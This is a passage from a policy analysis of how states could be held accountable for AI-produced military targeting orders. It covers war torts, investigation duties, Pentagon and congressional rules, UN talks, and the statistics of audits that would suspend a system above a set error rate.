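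Heller's answer is persuasive only where someone has measured the system's error rate, and he largely grants this. He calls his argument empirical and says that a state that wants to use the weapon must show that the weapon complies with the law at least as well as human soldiers would in the same situation. A state that doesn't know its system's error rate has not shown this. So although Heller is one of the best-known defenders of autonomous weapons, his position doesn't support fielding an unmeasured system. Bo's point about the existing gap still holds too, because a lower error rate would be no reason to stop asking who caused the remaining errors.

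### The state and "war torts"

A state is responsible for a wrongful act if the act is attributable to it and breaks one of its international obligations. Its soldiers' conduct in that role counts as its own, even when they exceed their orders. Nobody has to identify the guilty officer to hold the state responsible. If the staff skipped a feasible check that would have shown that the building was a school, the state has broken its duty to verify and owes reparation.

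An unknown error rate weakens the defence most in this kind of claim, because the claimant can argue that the missing tests were a neglected precaution. The state can reply that the officers checked this target by other means. If the mistake was reasonable despite every feasible precaution, then on the usual view there was no breach and the state owes nothing.

States more often pay without admitting liability. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on Flight 655, but did not accept legal liability in the settlement. Hathaway and Squires note in *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians* (2026) that civilians often receive no compensation even when a state has acted unlawfully.

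Crootof has proposed closing the gap with "war torts", modelled on the civil wrongs for which people can claim damages in ordinary courts. Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, was concerned that an autonomous weapon might sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly. That paper defined a war tort as a serious violation of the law of war for which the state would be accountable. Crootof (2022), in *War Torts*, went further, proposing that states pay for both lawful and unlawful acts that harm civilians. War crimes would still be prosecuted separately, just as a driver can face both a prosecution and a claim for damages.

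The 2022 version removes the hardest problems of proof. A family would not need to know what the officer saw, whether AI chose the target or how often the software was wrong. The family would still have to show whose weapon it was and what harm it did, which can be difficult, as cases such as Jamaame show.

Crootof also expects that having to pay would give states a reason to prevent harm, but the strength of that incentive depends heavily on the amount. Suppose an army gives 2,000 orders, 5 percent of them wrong, and each wrong order kills two civilians. At 100,000 dollars per death, the army would owe 20 million dollars. A testing programme that cost 5 million dollars and halved the errors would save 10 million in payments. If the payment were 6,000 dollars per death, roughly what the US military paid families after the attack on the Kunduz hospital, the programme would save only 600,000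 dollars, much less than it cost.

A rule close to strict liability also faces an objection of principle. In *Avoid or compensate?*, Ronen expects it to disrupt the balance of interests in the law of armed conflict. For example, an enemy who hides weapons among civilians might increase the compensation the attacker owes without paying anything himself. Restricting claims to violations, as in the 2016 version, would reduce this problem but would again require victims to prove a violation. A payment that requires no proof of fault also doesn't establish whether the order was warranted, so it can't replace an audit.

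### The duty to investigate

All of these routes depend on evidence that the attacking state usually holds, so its duty to investigate is important. Customary law requires states to investigate war crimes that their own forces may have committed and to prosecute suspects where appropriate. In 2019, the ICRC and the Geneva Academy, a Swiss institute for the law of war and human rights, published detailed guidelines on such investigations. The guidelines aren't binding, but they draw on existing law and military practice.

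Under the guidelines, forces record their operations, preserve evidence at the scene where they can, and report incidents up the chain of command. Someone then assesses the report or an outside allegation. If there are reasonable grounds to suspect a war crime, the state must open a criminal investigation. Other possible violations call for an administrative investigation, which can lead to discipline, new training or changed procedures.

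An effective investigation should be able to establish whether someone broke the law, what individual and systemic factors contributed, and what has to be put right. For criminal investigations, the guidelines ask for four main qualities:

- **Independence**: the people who investigate are free from the influence of those involved in the strike. They may belong to the armed forces.
- **Impartiality**: they start without a preferred result and follow evidence that points either way.
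- **Thoroughness**: they take all feasible steps to collect and analyse the relevant evidence, which after an AI-produced order would include logs and a preserved copy of the software.
- **Promptness**: they begin without unreasonable delay, before witnesses scatter or someone overwrites a database.

The guidelines also call for as much transparency as security permits. War makes some steps impossible, and an investigation doesn't fail merely because nobody could visit the site.

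The Minab investigation meets these criteria only in part. The general in charge came from outside Central Command and reported promptly, but his findings are unpublished and remain with the command whose staff prepared the strike. It is also unknown whether he looked beyond the school, as an inquiry into systemic causes would require.

Even a state that fully met this duty might still not know how often its system was wrong. The duty begins with a suspicion, usually after a report of dead civilians, so the state would mostly examine orders that drew complaints.

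## Institutions and rules that could compel an audit

An outside auditor needs the logs, the model and the target files to check orders that nobody complained about. An army is unlikely to hand these over unless someone with authority over it insists. Current US rules don't require this. Congress is considering rules that would require more, and UN talks are at an earlier stage.

### What the Pentagon requires of itself

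The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first published in 2012 and last updated in 2023, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Just Security describes the directive as calling for human judgement over the use of force and a legal review whenever the Pentagon buys or modifies an autonomous weapon. Published descriptions mention no duty to find out afterward what the weapon hit. The directive focuses on weapons that select their own targets, so it largely leaves out the Maven Smart System, where a person approves each strike.

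Section 1513 of the House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to extend the directive to AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on using force, according to JED's *House Armed Services Committee Approves FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). This would matter a good deal because most AI-produced orders come from decision-support systems. But the Pentagon would write the revised policy itself, and could comply without requiring any checks after a strike.

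The Pentagon once built an organisation to learn from bad strikes. In August 2022 it published an action plan for reducing civilian harm, and Crootof writes that it then hired about 166 people and set up new institutions. Under Defense Secretary Hegseth, she writes, the Pentagon scrapped the policies and closed the institutions. Shoker and Dorsey, however, cite the Pentagon's own annual report to say that its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank rather than closed, from roughly 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year. (They call this a cut of about two-thirds, but it is more than three-quarters.) The centre is still active, and the Pentagon credits it with adding a layer of information about civilians to Maven.

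The cuts could make an audit take much longer. If, as a hypothetical example, two investigators need two weeks to check one order, a sample of 200 orders would take 800 person-weeks. Working on nothing else, 40 people could finish in 20 weeks, while nine people would need about 89.

### Random samples and incident reports

A monthly review of randomly chosen orders is the only mechanism here that would produce a field error rate. A computer would pick the orders from the complete list, and investigators would establish what each strike hit. The Pentagon's testers or its civilian-protection centre could run the review, but someone outside the command that gave the orders should control the selection. A command that picks its own cases will be tempted to favour strikes with good video and an obvious military target.

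The review would depend on a complete strike log, access to the sites, and reviewers who don't use the same faulty database as the targeting staff. Even then, an army could learn that 15 percent of its orders were wrong and change nothing, unless some other rule attached a consequence to the result.

Incident reports take less work because they cover only the strikes where somebody noticed a problem. Just Security wants Congress to make the Pentagon disclose "if, when, and which targeting algorithms" played a part in harming civilians, including software that only supports decisions. The Pentagon couldn't have complied after the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, since Central Command said it had no way of knowing whether it had used AI there. To comply, the Pentagon would have to record its use of such software in every strike, because nobody knows in advance which strikes will harm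 civilians, and those records may be more useful than the incident reports.

A good reporting rule would cover near misses, such as the cancelled boarding of the Chinese cargo ship, as well as civilian deaths. People will file such reports only if doing so doesn't end their careers, which is why US civil aviation gives pilots who report their own mistakes limited protection from penalties.

The number of reports can't substitute for an error rate. If reports fall from 40 a year to 10, the software may have improved, or the office that receives them may have lost its staff.

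### Inspectors with security clearance

An inspector with clearance can read the intercepts, watch the video and question the operators. The US military used people with this access to investigate the Kabul and Minab strikes, but the public learned little from either inquiry. According to Just Security, the Kabul inspector general refused to disclose "methods, sources, tactics, techniques and procedures", and the Pentagon has withheld the Minab report. Both investigators also belonged to the armed forces they were investigating.

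Soldiers have made the same complaint about an inquiry into the deaths of their own comrades. Major Stephen Ramsbottom, who was wounded when an Iranian drone hit a US post in Kuwait, told the Associated Press that he wanted an investigation "from an outside source", according to WSOC-TV's *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses*. A US official said that the Army's investigators were trying to establish the facts of the attack, and that looking for wrongdoing would have required a different approach. The investigators recommended no disciplinary action. The case shows that inspectors' instructions affect what they look for, although it did not involve a wrongly chosen target. An inspector told to find out what happened at one school, for example, has no reason to sample the other targets struck that day.

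An inspector would need the right to choose which orders to examine and to run a copy of the software. The law should also set a date for publishing an unclassified summary, so that a command can't withhold the findings indefinitely. Inspectors should be protected from dismissal too, since other reviewers will have noticed that the Defense Intelligence Agency's director lost his job after the agency contradicted the president. They could work for the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress and whose head the Pentagon can't fire.

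### Contract terms

A supplier may hold the only copy of the model that produced an order. The army's contract can require the supplier to preserve every version, announce each retraining, keep logs in a fixed format and let cleared inspectors run their own test cases. These terms can be effective if the army insists on them, because a supplier that refuses risks losing payment.

US purchasing rules give little help in compelling an audit. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) followed two hypothetical purchases, one of an AI system and one of ordinary software, through the planning stage of the Pentagon's main process for buying software. At each step, they judged whether the rules gave explicit, partial or no direction. The rules consistently covered cybersecurity and building software in modules, but gave little or no direction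 on training data, tracing a model's outputs to their sources, when to retrain, or detecting a decline in performance. Supplementary guidance fills some of the gaps, but each programme office has to work out how to apply it. Lugo and Davis did not study signed contracts, so individual contracts may go further than the rules require.

Without such terms, the public would have to rely on suppliers to disclose their products' weaknesses voluntarily. Crootof thinks this is unrealistic, because contractors want the next contract and almost never play down what their products can do. Anthropic was an exception when it told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Claude a supply-chain risk, which Crootof interprets as a punishment meant to deter other companies. A clause requiring suppliers to report known weaknesses would make it harder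 to treat a warning as disloyalty, because the company would be fulfilling its contract.

The clause would still give access mainly to the army. If the army doesn't want an audit, it can leave its rights unused. The contract would have to name an outside inspector who could use them too.

### Congress

Congress can change the law, withhold money and issue subpoenas, so it has more power to compel an audit than anyone else outside the executive branch, but a minority in Congress has very little of that power. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that on 13 July 2026 more than two dozen Democratic senators asked for the Minab findings within a week, along with the Pentagon's plan for corrective action. The Pentagon replied that the investigation was ongoing. More than 70 Democratic lawmakers wrote to Hegseth in October,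 according to The Straits Times, and they couldn't compel an answer either.

Both chambers have included stronger provisions in their fiscal 2027 defence bills, H.R. 8800 in the House and S. 4784 in the Senate. The Straits Times reports that the House provision, proposed by Representative Sara Jacobs, would give the Pentagon 30 days after completing the Minab report to send it to the House Armed Services Committee. The Senate draft is meant to compel the release of that report and other civilian-harm investigations.

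Under the House wording, the 30 days begin only when the report is complete, so the Pentagon can postpone the deadline by continuing to call the investigation ongoing. A deadline that ran from the date of the strike would prevent this, perhaps with an interim report due after 90 days. Sending the report to a committee also doesn't make it public.

Neither provision seems to have become law by early December. Congress was still negotiating the final bill on 28 November, according to *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?* (Huber, 2026). The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls the bill's future uncertain, mainly because of disputes over total spending and possible new military action against Iran. Negotiators can drop provisions that one chamber has approved.

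Democrats won both chambers on 3 November and will take control in January. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) lists Adam Smith and Jack Reed as next in line to chair the House and Senate armed services committees. Reed was among the senators who signed the July letter. Their party has so far sent requests, but as chairmen they could pursue subpoenas.

On 20 November, President Trump ordered federal contractors to consult his administration before answering questions from Congress, and to withhold communications that the White House considers privileged. Companies that don't comply could lose their contracts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding* (2026). If a committee asked Palantir for Maven's logs, the company would have to consult the White House first. Executive privilege mainly protects the confidentiality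 of presidential deliberations, so it seems unlikely to cover a record of what an analyst's screen displayed. But a court fight over this could last longer than the committee's interest in a particular strike.

### The United Nations

In June 2026, states and other groups discussed military AI at informal UN exchanges in Geneva, which the General Assembly had called for in resolution 80/58. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) contains some of the most far-reaching proposals for that meeting. It calls on states to stop basing targeting decisions on any AI system until they ensure meaningful human control and require that systems be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. It also calls on them to disclose immediately what part AI plays in their use of force.

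Human Rights Watch also asks states to agree on good practice for testing, legal reviews, audits and reviews after strikes, and to give victims an accessible way to seek redress. These requests are closer to an audit than the moratorium is, and armies that would never accept a moratorium might accept some of them. The moratorium also has no measurable end point. It requires "reliability" but gives no error rate, so a state could declare its software reliable and critics could disagree, with no agreed test to settle the dispute.

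States have signed several declarations on responsible military AI, but none is a treaty, and Human Rights Watch criticises them for discussing responsibility only in abstract terms. Additional Protocol I legally requires states to review new weapons before using them, but not to publish the reviews. A group of government experts has been discussing autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement.

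As of June 2026, neither set of talks had produced a binding duty to audit AI-produced orders. The convention's members were due to discuss autonomous weapons again at a review conference in November, so the rules on those weapons may have changed since.

Even a binding duty to report would reveal only what each government chose to report, since no UN body can inspect a targeting cell without permission. A short standard form would still be useful. If a state published how many AI-produced orders it had carried out, how many of those it had checked, how it had chosen which to check, how many were wrong and how many it couldn't resolve, outsiders could calculate a range for the error rate. They would also see if a state had left out any of these figures.

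### Suspending a system above a 5 percent error rate

An audit changes little unless a bad result has consequences. The political analyst Brian Hudson, writing in Foreign Policy In Focus, wants Congress to adopt a "civilian stop rule". If there were credible evidence of grave civilian harm, the software would be suspended in comparable missions while independent reviewers examined the data and the approval process. The Pentagon would also have to explain publicly what the software had done. He notes that the House bill contains no automatic pause, and that the Pentagon made Maven a permanent programme in March while it was still investigating Minab.

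A rule that suspends a system after one disaster works quickly and needs no estimate of the error rate. But whether it takes effect depends on how much an army uses the system as well as how accurate the system is. Software that is wrong 1 percent of the time will produce about 20 wrong orders if it is used for 2,000 strikes, while software that is wrong 20 percent of the time will produce about two if it is used for ten. In this case, the more accurate software is much more likely to cause a disaster and be suspended.

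The alternative is to suspend a system when its field error rate exceeds a limit. Suppose the limit is 5 percent (an invented figure, since the law of war sets none) and an auditor checks a random sample of orders. The outcome then depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof.

If the auditor must prove that the error rate is above 5 percent, the usual method is to calculate how often a system with an error rate of exactly 5 percent would make at least as many errors by chance. The auditor suspends the system only if that probability is below 5 percent. Twelve errors in 100 orders would lead to suspension, because 12 or more would occur by chance only 0.4 percent of the time. Three errors in 30 would not, even though the observed rate of 10 percent is twice the limit, because three or more would occur by chance 19 percent of the time. At the same observed rate, ten errors in 100 would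 be enough to suspend the system. In a sample of 30, the auditor would have to find five.

If instead the military must prove with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 5 percent, it has to check enough orders to make a lucky result unlikely. When it finds no errors, it needs a sample size *n* for which:

```
0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05
n ≥ log(0.05) / log(0.95) = 58.4
```

It therefore needs to check 59 orders without finding an error. If it finds one error, it needs to check 93 orders in total, and if it finds four, it needs to check 181.

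| Result of the audit | Auditor must prove the rate is above 5% | Military must prove the rate is below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks any orders | Stays in use | Suspension |
| 0 errors in 30 | Stays in use | Suspension |
| 3 errors in 30 | Stays in use | Suspension |
| 0 errors in 59 | Stays in use | Stays in use |
| 5 errors in 100 | Stays in use | Suspension |
| 12 errors in 100 | Suspension | Suspension |

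Who benefits from poor data depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the auditor bears it, an army can protect its software by losing logs, keeping investigators away from sites or cutting the staff who check. An audit of 100 orders will suspend a system with a 10 percent error rate 55 percent of the time, but an audit of 30 will suspend it only 18 percent of the time. If the military bears the burden instead, gaps in the data help anyone who wants the system stopped, including an enemy who holds the ground and can keep investigators out.

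There is a good case for putting the burden on the military, because it keeps the logs, controls the software and decides how many people investigate, so it can prevent most of the gaps. Shoker and Dorsey call for proof before deployment, which would put the burden there. Just Security proposes a narrower requirement that commanders certify before deployment that someone has validated the software for local aid workers and civilian conditions. Human Rights Watch adds that withdrawing a system after fielding it too early is not a sufficient safeguard. If an army gives 2,000 orders before its first audit and 10 percent are wrong, it will have given 200 wrong orders before the audit can lead to a suspension.

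Good software can easily fail the 59-order test, though. A system that is wrong only 1 percent of the time has a 55 percent chance of getting through 59 checks without an error. If the test instead covers 181 orders and allows up to four errors, the same system passes 96 percent of the time. An army that trusts its software would thus have a reason to pay for more checks. If others had to prove that the software was bad, an army with bad software would have a reason to pay for fewer.

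A compromise would treat missing data according to who caused the gap. Suppose an auditor samples 100 orders and finds 74 correct and 6 wrong. Of the other 20, 8 have no logs, although the army was required to keep them, and 12 led to strikes on places the enemy now holds. The auditor counts the 8 as errors and leaves out the 12. That gives 14 errors in 88, which is enough to suspend the system even with the burden of proof on the auditor. If the army had kept logs showing that those 8 orders were correct, the result would be 6 errors in 88, and the system would stay in use. As with any unresolved orders, the auditor should also report the result with all 12 counted as errors.

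Frequent audits also raise the chance that an unlucky sample will suspend a system. If the auditor checks 100 orders every month and suspends the system at ten errors, a system with an error rate of exactly 5 percent has a 2.8 percent chance of suspension each month, but a 29 percent chance over a year. Raising the trigger to 12 errors lowers the yearly chance to about 5 percent. The trigger should be set before the audits begin, because afterward both sides will know which one suits them.

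### The military's objections

Armed forces can object that an audit would expose secrets, but a closed review answers much of this objection. Cleared inspectors would read the full files in a secure room and publish little more than the counts. A statement that 9 of 200 orders were wrong, for example, would not identify an informant. The public would still have to trust inspectors whose work it can't check. Sealed logs reduce this problem because, if a court holds digests of the files, a later government can open the files and establish whether the inspectors saw the real records.

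An enemy could also learn from the results how the software works. An overall error rate would do little to help someone hide a launcher, but a finding that the software misses launchers under bridges would help a great deal. Just Security concedes that its proposed emblem tests carry a similar risk, since an enemy might paint a red cross on an ammunition depot, although the law of war forbids this. Inspectors could publish the overall rate and keep the breakdown secret. They would then need the power to restrict the software's use where it performs badly, because outsiders who couldn't see the breakdown couldn't press for those restrictions.

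The objection about delay applies only to some mechanisms. Checking an order after the strike causes no delay, and computers can write most of the log. Proof before deployment and suspensions do take time. Human Rights Watch argues that a force that chooses a faster method can't use lack of time to excuse skipping precautions. This is convincing for planned strikes on fixed buildings, but less so when the force has to respond quickly to an enemy launcher.

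Audits may be too slow. A suspension rule that depended on site visits would probably not have taken effect during the 38 days in which US forces struck 13,000 targets in Iran. In a short war, only checks done before it starts, such as silent runs and planted test cases, produce results in time.

The hardest objection is that caution also leads to deaths. An officer who expects an audit may hesitate, and the launcher he spares may fire on a city. An audit that counts only false nominations would encourage that hesitation. Suppose 50 of 1,000 nominations are false, and a nervous staff rejects the 300 it is least sure of, including 40 of the false ones. The error rate falls from 5 percent to 1.4 percent, but the staff has also rejected 260 real targets. Auditors should estimate missed targets as well, and not treat every wrong order as grounds for punishment.

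Suspending a system can also raise the share of wrong orders if its replacement is less accurate. This would happen if software with a 6 percent error rate were suspended for exceeding a 5 percent limit and replaced by an older method with an 8 percent error rate. The rule should compare the software with whatever would replace it, which requires measuring both error rates.

Some evidence suggests that accuracy and effectiveness go together. Crootof cites research which found that special operations missions succeeded more often as their rate of civilian harm fell. This counts against the idea that an army must accept more civilian deaths to win, but it doesn't prove that caution has no military downside, because better intelligence might explain both trends.

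The table compares the mechanisms as they would work if a government adopted them.

| Mechanism | What it would see | Who would run it | What force it has | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of orders | Good and bad orders alike, and so the error rate | Military testers or a civilian-protection centre, with outside control of the selection | None, unless a suspension rule is tied to it | Incomplete strike logs, unreachable sites, too few staff |
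| Mandatory incident reports | Known harm, near misses, which software the staff used | Commands, reporting to the Pentagon and Congress | Legal duty, if Congress enacts one | Errors nobody notices, staff who fear punishment |
| Inspectors with clearance | Secret files, screens, the software itself | An inspector general or the Government Accountability Office | Access to files, but usually no power to stop strikes | Narrow instructions, unpublished findings, dismissal |
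| Contract terms | Model versions, training data, changes, supplier's logs | Purchasing officials, or an inspector whom the contract names | Payment and future contracts | An army that doesn't use its rights |
| Disclosure to Congress | Whatever reports and testimony it can obtain | Armed services committees | Law, budget, subpoenas | Minority status, privilege claims, deadlines that start at "completion" |
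| International reporting | What each state chooses to report | A UN body or a meeting of treaty members | Mostly political pressure | No right of inspection, agreement by consensus |
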